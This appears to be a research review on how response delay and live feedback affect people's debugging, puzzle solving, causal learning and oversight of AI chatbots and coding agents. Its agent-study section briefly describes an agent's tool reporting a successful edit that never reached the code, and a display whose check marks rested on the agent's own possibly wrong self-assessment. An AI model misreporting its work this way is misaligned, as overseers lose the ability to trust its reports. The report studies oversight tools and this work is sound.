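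The live group fixed bugs an average of 5.6 minutes after introducing them, compared with 18.5 minutes for the other group. The live group also took less time in total, 135 minutes compared with 204, but this difference was not significant because people varied so much. The number of bugs people introduced did not differ significantly either.

Repair time includes the time before a developer starts looking for a bug. Many developers without the live display wrote a whole program before debugging it, while most of those with it checked their work as they went. If someone writes a bug in the second minute and first looks for it in the twentieth, the repair time is long even if they then find it immediately. The threefold difference in repair time therefore does not show that people with the live display were three times better at diagnosing bugs.

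Checking early still makes it easier to tell which change caused a result. Tanimoto claims this benefit for live programming, but people can get it without a live tool. In the first of the three tasks, every developer in both groups tested after each small change. An overseer could likewise rerun a set of saved messages after each new instruction, even if that takes a minute. This requires some discipline, and a live tool may be useful mainly because it makes that discipline unnecessary.

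### Automatic feedback and feedback on request

A live tool is usually both fast and automatic. Hundhausen and Brown (2007), in *An experimental study of the impact of visual semantic feedback*, treated these as separate properties and tested the second. They compared three versions of a programming environment for beginners. One gave no picture of what the program was doing, one drew the picture when the student pressed a "run" button, and one redrew it after every keystroke. Students made significantly fewer errors with either kind of picture than with none, but the researchers found no significant difference between the automatic picture and the one on request. (The review by Rein and colleagues describes the experiment as finding no significant effect at all, which conflicts with its abstract.)

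Hundhausen and Brown conclude that the benefits of continuous updating may not justify the cost of building it. They advise designers to consider when programmers are ready to use feedback and what it should contain. Their argument also applies to AI systems, where automatic feedback costs money to run as well as to build. A tool that sends 200 test messages whenever the overseer pauses while typing will spend most of its budget testing half-finished instructions. Sending the messages only when the overseer presses a button might teach the overseer just as much.

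Beginners may have been the wrong people to test, however, because they struggle with the basics and may not know how to use extra information. Rein and colleagues analyzed results from 37 students with at least nine months' experience of Squeak/Smalltalk, an environment in which programmers can inspect and change a program while it runs. Each student repaired four faults in a game of about 3,000 lines of code, two with the usual live tools and two without them. Without the live tools, students still had a basic debugger but had to restart the game to see the effect of an edit.

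Participants worked significantly faster with the live tools (p = .04). The advantage looked larger for the harder faults, but the experiment was too small to confirm this. Some of the difference may have come from taking away tools that participants were used to. Only 2 of 148 repairs were wrong, which left little room for accuracy to vary. Accuracy was probably this high because the researchers told participants to keep going until they would be willing to commit the change to a real project. Another 15 attempts ran past the 60-minute limit, five with the live tools and ten without.

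In this experiment, quicker access to information saved time without making the finished repairs noticeably more accurate. This makes sense when people can tell whether a repair has worked. If players keep falling through the floor of the game, the programmer knows the fault is still there. An overseer rarely has such a clear sign of when to stop, because a bot that behaves well in twenty tests may still promise a refund in the next one.

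### A tie-breaking bug in AI-written code

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether live feedback helps people judge code they did not write. This is closer to oversight because the programmer must decide whether to trust an AI system's output. The researchers built LEAP, a Python editor that offers several AI-written solutions to a programming problem. Eight of the 17 participants used a version that displayed the program's values beside each line of code and updated them after every edit. The other nine had a "Run" button and a panel showing the program's printed output. For each of two main tasks, all participants had ten minutes and the same five AI suggestions.

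One task was to find the most frequent pair of neighboring letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. In "banana", "an" and "na" both occur twice, so the correct answer is "an". None of the five suggestions was correct. A typical one counted the pairs correctly but returned the last of those tied for the highest count, which for "banana" would be "na". That answer looks fine at first because "na" is one of the two most common pairs. The full list of counts can reveal the tie, but someone who sees only "na" has to suspect it. The string in the experiment made the tie hard to see at a glance.

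Three people without the live display submitted a solution with this bug and didn't realize it was wrong. One of them never ran the code. The other two tried only one suggestion each, and one of those two relied partly on a code comment that described alphabetical tie-breaking, which the code did not implement.

The other task was to compute statistics from a table of data about dogs, using the Python library pandas. Two of the five suggestions were correct. Three people without the live display ran out of time before working out which suggestions to trust. One added print statements to each suggestion, reran them all and lost track of which had looked promising.

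Ferdowsi and colleagues call the first kind of failure over-reliance and the second under-reliance. One sentence in their paper mistakenly applies "under-reliance" to people who correctly identified a bug but ran out of time while fixing it, although the results count them as successes. The under-reliance cases are the people who ran out of time during validation. Even these cases may not all show under-reliance, since a person who is still checking when time runs out may just be slow.

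All six failures came from the group without the live display, but the difference was not significant in either task (p = .206 in each). If three of the 17 people would have failed a task with either tool, a random split into groups of eight and nine would put all three in the same group about a fifth of the time.

In the talk *co-active ai-assisted programming*, Polikarpova (2026), one of LEAP's creators, reports that six participants misjudged their solutions without the display and none did with it. The talk omits the significance test and slightly misdescribes the failures. One person failed both tasks, so the six failures came from five people, and three of the six were timeouts. Counting people who failed at least once gives five of nine without the display and none of eight with it, and the same statistical test gives p = .03. That is more impressive, but this count was chosen after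 the results were known, and it combines two quite different problems. The result is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more people.

How people found the bug is more informative than the totals. Five of the eight people with the live display noticed the tie by looking at intermediate values. Of the eight who worked from an AI suggestion without the display, only one noticed it that way, and four others found the bug by other means. In the pandas task, people with the display also spent less of their time reading the suggestions (a median of 14% versus 30%) and reported less effort and frustration.

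### Separating speed from intermediate values

Unlike the "Run" button, LEAP's display updated by itself and showed what happened inside the program. The other experiments also changed more than one thing, in different combinations.

| Experiment | What the live version changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wilcox and colleagues | No 90 second wait; automatic updates; values did not vanish after an edit | The values that each run displayed |
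| Hundhausen and Brown | Automatic updates instead of a "run" button | The kind of picture shown |
| Krämer and colleagues | Automatic updates; values beside each line | Access to a debugger |
| Rein and colleagues | Tools for inspecting and changing a running program | A basic debugger |
| Ferdowsi and colleagues | Automatic updates; values beside each line | The AI suggestions |

Of these, only the 1997 experiment imposed a long wait while keeping the displayed information much the same, and it found no overall difference in accuracy. In the LEAP experiment, the programs were short and should have run almost immediately in both versions. Without the display, the programmer's own work was the slow part. To check a value, a person had to decide what to print, add a print statement, run the code and match the output to the right line, then repeat this for the next suggestion. A faster computer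 would not have removed these steps, but they are still a kind of latency, because someone who wants to know how often each letter pair occurs sees nothing useful until they are done.

A proper test would use four groups. Two would see only the final output, either immediately or after a delay of perhaps 30 seconds, and two would also see the intermediate values, with the same timing. None of these experiments used this design, and Rein and colleagues list the question of short access time versus better tools as open. The existing evidence weakly suggests that intermediate values matter more than the delay, mainly because so many people used them to find the tie in the letter-pair task.

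More recent work on AI coding agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, suggests the same thing. *AgentStepper* (2026) describes a debugger that lets people step through an agent's actions and see each change it makes to the code. In one test, a bug prevented an agent's edit from reaching the code, but the agent's tool reported success, so the failure was visible in the code but not in the log. Across two such bugs, people with the debugger found the cause in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 for people without it. Each group had only five or six people, so the exact success rates mean little.

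*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a visual display of a coding agent's steps over the agent's ordinary logs. Its 20 participants answered multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where it went wrong and why. In *The Observability Gap* (2026), people's feedback on a coding agent's visible output did not lead the agent to a solution, and it alternated between different failures. Adding a small amount of knowledge about the code fixed this. More rounds of feedback, however fast, may therefore achieve little if the person can only describe symptoms.

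None of these agent studies varied delay. For a customer-service bot, the equivalents of intermediate values would be the order record the bot looked up, the policy text it retrieved, and the decision of any filter that screened its reply. Showing these to the overseer might help more than cutting a few seconds from each response. The language model's own internal values are harder to interpret because they are long lists of unlabeled numbers, whereas a Python programmer can immediately understand "an: 2, na: 2".

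Waiting may matter more when an agent takes minutes instead of seconds. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks on websites. Eight wanted to leave it running, do something else and review the result later, largely because it was slow. They then found the record of its actions long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing the moment. Long delays can thus lead overseers to reconstruct what an agent did instead of watching it work.

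### Confidence without accuracy

In the 1997 experiment, 75% of participants said they were more confident in the program they had debugged with live feedback, although overall accuracy was almost the same with and without it. Some of this confidence may have been justified, because 15 participants had live feedback on the Lock program, where it helped. But even if all 15 felt more confident in their live work, so did roughly seven of the 14 who had live feedback on the LED program, where the live group did slightly worse.

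In Krämer and colleagues' study, too, every developer who used the live display said it made them more confident that their code was correct, and all but one said it helped them understand code. The researchers did not test understanding separately, so we can't tell how much of this confidence was justified.

The LEAP results tentatively suggest the opposite pattern. In the letter-pair task, the median participant without the live display strongly agreed that their solution was correct for the inputs they had seen, and agreed that it would work on new ones. With the display, the median answers were "agree" and "neutral". Neither difference was significant, but lower confidence makes sense, because the display showed people a problem that others missed. The median time was also almost four minutes longer with the display, but this difference disappeared when Ferdowsi and colleagues excluded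 people who had submitted a wrong solution. Some people without the display had apparently finished sooner because they hadn't noticed that anything was wrong.

Confidence may therefore rise when feedback mostly shows a program working and fall when it exposes a flaw. An overseer can easily end up with feedback that mostly shows success. If a bot handles 99% of messages well, a faster tool will mainly show the overseer good replies faster.

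Extra information can also raise confidence without exposing more errors. In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people judged whether the agent Magentic-UI had answered questions correctly. Each person used the standard record of the agent's actions for half the questions and a redesigned display for the other half. The new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence and green check marks for requirements the agent rated as met. The check marks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so they could be wrong.

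| | Standard record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people caught an error (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy amounts to two judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain did not come from catching more errors. With the new display, people caught errors about 40 seconds sooner, but they were also considerably more confident about the 11 wrong answers they missed. The sample is too small for precise estimates, and the researchers say that the check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. An organization that measured only speed and user confidence would have recorded a clear improvement in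 oversight.

Programmers can be badly calibrated even without a persuasive display. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) had 86 Python programmers judge AI-written assertions, which are statements about what should be true when a program runs. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-English explanations did not help overall. An explanation may just repeat the AI's mistake in more convincing words. A live display could in principle do better, because running the program can show that an assertion is false, but only if the programmer tries an input on which the assertion fails.

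## Delay, planning and learning what causes what

In the 1997 debugging experiment, people with delayed feedback corrected nearly as many bugs with far fewer edits. Perhaps the wait made them think harder before each edit. Puzzle experiments support that idea. When a move takes more time or effort, people plan more and often need fewer moves. But experiments on causal learning suggest that when the result of an action arrives a few seconds late, people often fail to notice that the action caused it.

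### Costly moves

In the 8-puzzle, the player slides eight tiles, one at a time, around a square frame with room for nine until they match a target arrangement. In 1998, Kenton O'Hara and Stephen Payne had some people make each move with a single key press and others by typing a string of characters. The people who typed strings paused longer between moves and needed fewer of them. Chambers (2006), in *Interfaces to Encourage Look-ahead*, reports that they also mentioned plans more often when thinking aloud, and that by the end of testing they took less time per puzzle. They kept their advantage after switching to an interface where moves took little effort, so they had apparently learned a better way to solve the puzzle.

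Svendsen had found something similar in 1991 with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Participants used either a mouse or typed commands, and continued until they had solved a five-disk version twice in a row in the minimum number of moves or had made twenty attempts. Those who typed needed fewer attempts. Svendsen thought that the two interfaces produced different kinds of learning, while O'Hara and Payne suspected that typing simply made each move take more effort. To check, they gave everyone a keyboard and varied only the effort each move took. Chambers reports that people whose moves took more effort again solved the puzzle in fewer moves.

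Typing takes effort as well as time, so these experiments do not isolate delay. O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, came closer to doing so by locking people out of the 8-puzzle for a moment after every move. (Chambers gives the lockout as about 4 seconds, but attributes it to a different puzzle.) People planned more and found shorter solutions, as they did in an office administration task. In another experiment, only undoing a move carried a penalty, and people still planned more.

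Solving a puzzle in fewer moves is a good result because the player already knows what each move will do, so extra moves are wasted. An overseer probing a chatbot does not know the reply in advance, so an extra probe can reveal something. An overseer who plans carefully but tests very little may therefore never see an important failure.

### The soft constraints account

The psychologists Gray and Fu explain such results with a theory of "soft constraints". Hard constraints determine what a person can do with an interface, while soft constraints make some ways of using it easier than others. People come to favor the easier ways without deciding to. Morgan and Patrick, in *Paying the price works*, describe these as choices about how to spend the next third of a second to three seconds. People save time on each small step, even if a different approach would be faster overall.

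Suppose someone copying a diagram needs ten glances at it, but could memorize it in ten seconds. Glancing is faster if each glance takes half a second, but memorizing is faster if each takes three seconds. Fu and Gray found this kind of shift when people copied patterns of colored blocks. With an extra one-second delay before the pattern appeared, people looked at it less often, placed more blocks from memory after each look, and made more mistakes.

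An overseer faces a similar trade-off. If a chatbot replies immediately, sending a message takes less effort than predicting the answer. If each reply takes a minute, it may be worth predicting the answers first and sending only the messages whose answers are in doubt. But the theory describes automatic choices that take seconds, and people may decide how to spend a minute differently.

### A 2.5 second wait to see the goal

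The effect of a delay depends on which step it slows down. In *Planning with Information Access Costs in Mind* (Waldron, Patrick and colleagues, 2006), 72 students rearranged ten colored blocks on a grid to match a target. Some had to type each move instead of pressing an arrow key, which added about 2.5 seconds per move. Separately, some had to hold the mouse over the target for 2.5 seconds before they could see it.

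Slowing down each move reduced the average number of moves per puzzle from 44.6 to 35.8, while delaying the view of the target raised it from 38.0 to 42.4. People who had to wait to see the target also more often said they had finished when the patterns did not match, about 19 times per hundred puzzles compared with 6. Total time rose in both cases.

*The influence of goal-state access cost on planning during problem solving* (Waldron, Patrick and Duggan, 2011) reports two more experiments on the effect of waiting to see the target. The number of moves did not change significantly in either, but the wait changed how people worked. In the first experiment, they made 9.5 moves per look at the target with the wait and 1.1 without it. In the second, which used a harder puzzle, people thinking aloud stated a plan before moving 2.4 times per puzzle with the wait and 0.2 times without it. Total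 time rose from 64 to 85 seconds in the first experiment, largely because of the waits themselves, and did not change significantly in the second.

In the 2006 version, people with a hidden target could never see the target and their own blocks at the same time. In 2011 their own blocks stayed visible, so they could compare the two while planning, which may explain why the wait no longer did harm. An overseer comparing a bot's replies with a policy document might likewise lose more from switching between windows than from waiting for either one.

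Morgan and Patrick did find that people reached better solutions with the same 2.5 second wait. They gave 36 students a series of four-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles that each take at least 15 moves.

| Average per person | Goal always visible | Mouse movement to see goal | Mouse movement and 2.5 second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before first move, excluding waits | 7.7 s | 9.1 s | 11.2 s |
| Moves per puzzle | 22.7 | 21.7 | 18.2 |
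| Puzzles solved in 15 moves | 13% | 22% | 50% |
| Time per puzzle, including waits | 53.3 s | 55.7 s | 49.5 s |

The wait did not increase total time, because people looked at the goal only once or twice per puzzle and spent about four seconds in total getting to see it. Only the group with the wait got steadily better at finding perfect solutions. The mouse movement alone, which took about half a second per look, made no significant difference to the solutions.

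Morgan and Patrick chose this puzzle partly because four disks are easy to remember. The positions of ten colored blocks are much harder to remember, and people who fill their memory with the goal may have little left for planning. In a second experiment with 54 students, they interrupted some puzzles for ten seconds. After an interruption, people who had to wait to see the goal finished in fewer moves than people who could always see it, and they could often carry on without looking at the goal again.

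### Freedom to plan

Making people plan is less effective than giving them a reason to. Chambers required some players of the 8-puzzle to enter at least three moves at a time. They did no better than people who entered one at a time, and may have done worse. When a scoreboard rewarded longer sequences but left the length up to the player, people needed fewer moves and no more time. Chambers also found that slowing the computer's responses improved performance in puzzles about measuring water with jars of different sizes. But people adapted to the delay, and the effect was smaller than with the earlier methods.

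An overseer can wait minutes for feedback, and the only experiment in this report with delays that long dates from 1971. In *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer*, Seven, Boehm and Watson (1971) gave 20 people a planning problem to solve on JOSS, an early interactive system. The system locked 12 of them out for a fixed time after each set of results. Compared with people who could use the system whenever they liked, those locked out for 5 minutes produced better solutions, finished sooner and took up less of the computer's time. Lockouts of 8 minutes disrupted people's work, particularly that of experienced users.

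The groups were very small, so the cutoff between five and eight minutes means little. But the setup resembles testing an AI model more closely than a tile puzzle does, because people could look at new results during the pause. Designers have since tried much shorter forced waits before showing people an AI system's advice.

### Learning hidden rules

The number of moves people make does not show whether they understand a system. *The role of interface style in planning during problem solving* (van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf, 2005) reports an experiment in which 32 students moved colored balls between boxes without being told the rules. For half of them, the interface grayed out the buttons for illegal moves. For the other half, every button looked active, but illegal moves had no effect.

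Afterwards, people without the gray buttons correctly answered an average of 1.95 of three questions about the rules, compared with 1.0 for people with the buttons. Both groups had solved the same number of puzzles in about the same time. Telling people to plan carefully did not affect their knowledge of the rules. In an earlier version of the experiment, the advantage in knowledge remained eight months later.

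People benefited here from having to work out the rules, rather than from a difficult interface. Their feedback was fast, since they saw immediately when an illegal move had failed. Similarly, an overseer who reads an automatically generated list of a bot's weaknesses might remember less than one who finds them by testing, even if both tools are equally quick.

Holst, Churchill and Gilmore (1997), in *Balloons, Boats and Ponies*, also studied how people discover a hidden rule. Twenty-two students played a game in which bears fetch honey from across a river, and monsters steal any honey that travels by boat. Half the students dragged characters around a map, while the other half chose each move from lists on a separate screen and had to look up where everything was.

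People with the lists searched for information 12 times before their first move, while people with the map searched 1.4 times. They discovered the problem with the monsters after 1.3 moves instead of 7.2. But they got no further in the game, and had no significant advantage in a second game with the same structure. Holst and colleagues say the word "cost" has become too vague because it covers typing, remembering, searching and planning. They argue that a cost helps when it directs attention to the problem and hurts when it directs attention to the interface. A plain wait doesn't direct attention to either, so its effect depends on what people do with the time.

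### Late results and missed causes

In all these puzzles, people could see what their moves did. In causal learning experiments, they have to find out whether an action does anything at all. Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson (1989) had people press a key and judge how much this caused a triangle on a screen to light up. People could tell a working key from a useless one when the triangle lit up immediately or after 2 seconds, but not when it lit up after 4 seconds or more.

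In *Instrumental judgment and performance under variations in action-outcome contingency and contiguity*, Shanks and Dickinson (1991) tested whether the delay also changed what people did. Each press of the space bar had a 75% chance of lighting the triangle after 0, 2 or 4 seconds. For comparison, the computer then replayed the same pattern of flashes regardless of whether people pressed the bar. Twelve people rated the bar's effect from 0 to 100. Another twelve played for points, gaining three for every flash and losing one for every press.

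The ratings fell as the delay grew, although the bar was equally effective at every delay. Raters could still distinguish the working bar from the useless one at 4 seconds, unlike in the 1989 study, so there is no sharp cutoff. The people playing for points did worse. A press was worth 0.75 × 3 − 1 = 1.25 points on average regardless of the delay, so they should have pressed just as often at every delay. But with a delay of 2 or 4 seconds, they pressed the working bar no more than the useless one.

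Causes and effects were hard to match partly because people kept acting while they waited. At the 4-second delay, the raters pressed about once every 2.6 seconds, so they had often pressed again before the flash caused by an earlier press appeared. On average, a flash came 2.3 seconds after the latest press, whether or not that press had caused it. An overseer who edits a chatbot's instructions while an earlier test is still running creates the same confusion, unless the tool records which version of the instructions produced each reply.

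The advantage of immediate results appeared again in later work, including all four experiments in Reed's *Human Causality Detection and Judgment With Unsignaled and Signaled Delayed Outcomes*.

### Expecting the delay

People are used to computers that respond immediately, so participants may have dismissed the key as a cause because the light came later than they expected. In *Causal Induction from Continuous Event Streams*, Buehner and May (2009) describe their earlier experiments on the role of such expectations. When participants knew that the effect might take time, delays of up to four seconds no longer harmed their judgments.

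In the 2009 experiments, people watched a film of a tank driving over sensor disks. Explosions followed either immediately or after a delay of 2 or 5 seconds. The instructions mentioned that unseen aircraft might also bomb the tank, although this never happened. When the explosions were delayed, people generally attributed them less to the disks and more to other causes.

This kind of mistake can do more damage than simply overlooking some evidence. A standard measure of how strongly a cause *c* affects an event *e* is

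Δ*P* = *P*(*e* given *c*) − *P*(*e* without *c*)

Suppose a viewer mentally divides the film into 100 short intervals. The tank crosses a disk in 40 of them, and the disks cause 30 explosions. If the viewer attributes every explosion to the disks, Δ*P* is 30/40 − 0/60 = 0.75. If 20 of the explosions come late and the viewer blames them on aircraft, Δ*P* becomes 10/40 − 20/60, or about −0.08. The viewer would then think that the disks slightly protect the tank. Delay can therefore make a strong cause seem to have no effect, or even the opposite effect.

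Simply watching for longer did not help people discover the delayed effect, but it did help if they had first seen film in which nothing exploded by itself. An overseer can do the equivalent by running the unedited bot first and recording how often it fails. Someone who knows that the bot almost never promises refunds under the old instructions will be less likely to dismiss a late refund promise as a coincidence.

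### Patterns that are hard to put into words

Delay may also affect some kinds of knowledge more than others. Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003), in *Delayed Feedback Effects on Rule-Based and Information-Integration Category Learning*, had people sort images into categories and told them after each attempt whether they were right. In one version, people could sort by a simple rule they could state in words. In the other, they had to combine two features in a way that is hard to describe, and learned to do it by feel.

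Waiting up to 10 seconds for feedback did not harm people's learning of a simple rule, but a delay of as little as 2.5 seconds harmed learning by feel. People with delayed feedback were more likely to fall back on a simple rule that did not fit the categories. This effect seems to depend on details of the setup, since Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012) found that it disappeared when they changed the pattern that filled the screen during the wait.

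If the finding applies to AI systems, an overseer with a slow tool might settle for a simple rule, such as "the bot gives in to angry customers", when the real pattern depends on tone and order history together. Chatbot replies often take longer than 2.5 seconds. But people in these experiments sorted hundreds of images and were told little more than "right" or "wrong", whereas an overseer can reread a whole conversation and think about it.

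### Systems that change during the wait

Unlike a chatbot in a test window, which does nothing until the next message, a deployed one keeps talking to customers while its overseer waits to see whether a change has worked. Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, studied a task with this difficulty by having people manage a simulated inventory while sales fluctuated. They varied how long decisions took to have an effect and how strong the side effects were. As the delays and side effects grew, participants fell further short of the best possible performance. Participants made too little allowance for either.

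Overcorrection is a familiar problem with slow systems. A manager orders more stock, sees the shelves still empty, orders again, and ends up with far too much. Similarly, the overseer of a customer-service bot could tighten a filter against refund promises, see no change in the figures because complaints take a week to come in, and tighten it again. The bot may then refuse refunds that customers are entitled to. Planning helps only if the overseer remembers the changes that have yet to take effect.

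### Which situation an overseer is in

One way to reconcile these findings is that delay can help when people already know the rules and can plan their steps, but tends to hurt when they have to infer the rules from results. Someone who knows how tiles slide can work out several moves in advance, so a delay after each move gives them a reason to plan. Someone who doesn't know whether a key lights a triangle can't work that out in advance and has to press the key to find out.

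This is an interpretation, because none of these experiments compared the same delay with known and unknown rules. The two groups of experiments also delayed different things. The puzzles mostly delayed people's next action or their view of the goal, whereas the triangle experiments delayed the result itself. That difference could explain much of the disagreement even if knowing the rules had no effect.

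An overseer facing an unfamiliar model is mainly in the second situation. Nobody can work out from first principles how the model will respond to a reworded instruction. The same message may also get different replies on different runs, much as the working key lit the triangle only 75% of the time. The overseer needs to see many results and know which change produced each one, and fast feedback helps with both.

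However, an ordinary chat window removes much of what made the triangle experiments difficult. The reply appears directly below the message that produced it, the overseer expects to wait, and the bot writes only in reply. A ten-second wait in a chat window therefore probably harms causal learning less than a four-second delay did in the triangle experiments. The danger is greater on a monitoring dashboard, where a change in the complaint rate could come from a new instruction, a colleague's edit or an unusual group of customers. Labeling each conversation with the version of the instructions the bot was using would help, even if complaints still took a week to arrive.

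The effect of delay may also change as the overseer gains experience. An overseer who has found that the bot gives in on the third complaint can plan a test to separate the effect of the number of complaints from that of the customer's tone. A slower tool may do little harm at that stage, and a pause between reading a result and sending the next message might even lead to a better test. But if the overseer has the wrong rule, careful planning could produce a series of tests that never expose the mistake.

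## How the timing of chatbot answers changes judgments of them

In the experiments on exploration, debugging and puzzles, delay changed what people did and noticed. With a chatbot, people may also treat the wait as evidence about the answer. An overseer who believes a slow reply was carefully considered may give it more credit than its content deserves. Results from two 2026 studies, a controlled experiment with paid participants and a study of visitors to a public website, seem to conflict on whether waiting makes an answer look better.

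### The same model after 2, 9 or 20 seconds

Tan and colleagues had 240 US adults complete three short writing tasks with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half did creative tasks, such as inventing a slogan, and the rest did advice tasks, such as improving an email to a friend who wanted to quit a marketing job. Each person had a fixed wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before every answer began. People could send as many prompts as they liked, but had to let each answer finish before sending the next prompt.

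The length of the wait did not significantly affect the number of prompts. People sent an average of 6.2 prompts for the creative tasks and 5.1 for the advice tasks, and only the type of task had a reliable effect. An extra half second made people explore charts less, but these participants needed few answers. They averaged fewer than six prompts each, so the longest wait added less than two minutes, compared with the shortest, to a session that typically lasted 25 minutes. For an overseer sending fifty probes, the same difference would add a quarter of an hour.

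Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 12 said it had changed how they used the chatbot, for instance by making them put more into each prompt. Seven of the 12 were in the 20-second group.

Afterwards, people rated the answers on seven qualities from 1 to 7. The average rating for thoughtfulness was 5.76 after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. The average rating for usefulness rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9 seconds, and the rating at 20 seconds did not differ reliably from either. The wait had no significant effect on ratings of trust, clarity, relevance or the other two qualities.

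These effects are modest. Thoughtfulness ratings at 2 and 9 seconds differ by about a third of a standard deviation. After a strict correction for testing seven ratings, the thoughtfulness result (p = .007) would be borderline and the usefulness result (p = .028) would not be significant.

### Delay read as deliberation

About 27% of people in the 2-second group said they noticed a delay, compared with 66% in the 9-second group and 82% in the 20-second group. Tan and colleagues asked the 140 people who noticed a delay how it affected them, and 63 said it made little or no difference. But 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and some of them expected a better answer as a result. Others suspected a technical fault, including one who wrote that the wait "made me question if my internet cut off".

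Both groups were wrong about the system. The server sent each prompt to GPT-4o immediately and began receiving the answer, but held the text in memory until the assigned time had passed. The model did the same kind of work in every group, and a timer caused the difference between a 2-second and a 20-second wait. A person who saw the longer wait as deliberation therefore had a false structural mental model of the chatbot.

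Overseers can easily mistake a slow answer for a careful one. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they reply, often take longer because they do more computation. But busy servers or a slow connection can also cause a wait, and these causes look the same in a chat window. Suppose a customer-service bot takes 15 seconds to refuse one refund and 2 seconds to grant another. The overseer might conclude that the bot checked the refund policy before refusing, and expect it to be equally careful next time. If the server was just busy, that expectation has no basis. The overseer could find out whether the bot checked the policy from a log of what it looked up and when.

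The experiment does not show that this belief caused the higher ratings. The researchers counted comments about deliberation but did not test whether the people who made them gave higher scores.

Long waits can also make people judge an AI system more harshly. Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, had 54 people talk aloud with nine characters in virtual reality. A language model wrote the characters' replies, which began after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. When the characters waited silently, people rated them as less competent after 6.5 seconds than after 1.5. In some conditions, the character touched its chin or head and said something like "Hmm, let's see...". This made the longer waits feel shorter but did not reliably make the character seem more competent. In spoken conversation, people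 usually answer each other in under a second, so a long silence suggests something has gone wrong, but users of a text chatbot are more used to pauses.

### Stored answers on compar:IA

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied a much larger group of people, whose questions did not come from the researchers. Its main source was compar:IA, a website run by the French Ministry of Culture. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor can vote for one or call it a tie. Such sites are called arenas, and their votes are often used to rank models.

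In March 2026, compar:IA began storing answers to opening prompts to save money. When a visitor typed a prompt that the same model had recently answered, the server chose at random between showing a stored answer and asking the model for a new one, which appeared as the model wrote it. The programmers wanted stored answers to look like new ones, so they had the server send the text in small pieces with short pauses. However, a bug cut these pauses short whenever the other model produced text. The median stored answer took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, compared with 4.3 seconds for new answers.

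In most data from real use, slow answers differ from fast ones in other ways too, because hard questions and strong models both tend to take more time. On compar:IA, a random draw decided whether a visitor saw a new or a stored answer from a given model to a given prompt, so visitors' questions and expectations should have been similar in the two cases.

When visitors chose between a stored answer and a new one, the stored answer won only 22% of the 474 votes that picked a winner. Comparing answers to the same prompt, Chen and colleagues estimate that displaying an answer instantly lowered its chance of winning such a vote by about 26 percentage points.

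They also followed 265 texts that received decisive votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of those votes when streamed and 29% when shown at once. The figures don't add up to 100% because each text competed against other answers, not itself. The comparison is not fully random, because a text has to appear as a new answer before the server can store it, but it does rule out worse writing as the reason stored answers lost. Stored answers were also rarely out of date, since they typically appeared within an hour of the original, and the penalty was nearly as large when the researchers left out prompts that depended on the date.

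Visitors could attach labels to their votes, and they labeled the same text differently depending on whether it streamed or appeared all at once. When it appeared all at once, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. Since the text was the same, visitors must have overlooked some mistakes when it streamed or reported mistakes that were not there when it appeared all at once. The labels were optional and came with the vote, so some visitors may have picked them to justify a choice they had already made. An overseer's label of "superficial" may partly reflect how the answer was displayed.

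Some of the penalty for instant display came from the contrast with a neighboring answer that was still appearing on screen. Visitors could also give individual answers a thumbs-up, and did so for 5.6% of answers when both were new. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a stored answer next to a new one, but only 1.4 points lower when both were stored, so instant display lowered the rate even without the contrast.

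The draw only covered prompts that several people had typed in exactly the same words. Many were short questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and the ten most common prompts accounted for 62% of the answers in the comparison. Leaving out the prompt with the most votes barely changed the result. But overseers mostly write unusual prompts and read the replies with some care, so the effect on them could be smaller.

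### Slow answers and lost follow-up questions

The random draw did not affect how long the models took to write new answers, so Chen and colleagues studied those waits using congestion as a natural experiment, a situation in which outside events vary something much as an experimenter would. When a model's provider was busy, the model answered everybody slowly. The researchers predicted each visitor's wait from how slowly the same model had answered other visitors that day, allowing for the length of the answers. They used other visitors' waits because a hard question may slow the answer to the visitor who asks it, but can't slow the answers to everyone else.

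This method assumes that congestion affects visitors only through the wait. That is not quite certain, because models wrote somewhat less reasoning text on busy days, and a blocked server could also have slowed the website. Because this method has no random draw, its evidence is weaker than the evidence on stored answers.

Across 324,029 conversations in which both answers were new, slower answers did not win more votes. Based on congestion, doubling the time an answer took was estimated to reduce its chance of winning a decisive vote by about 2 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from a 5.4-point loss to a 1.4-point gain, so slowness is unlikely to give an answer a large advantage.

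Longer waits did make visitors less likely to continue. Visitors asked a second question in 23% of conversations, and each doubling of the wait lowered this share by about 1.3 percentage points. The estimate based on congestion alone was similar but less precise. Most of the drop occurred in the slowest conversations. The share hardly changed across the fastest 80% of conversations, where typical waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds. In the slowest 10%, where the median wait was nearly two minutes, it was 3.6 percentage points lower than in the fastest 10%.

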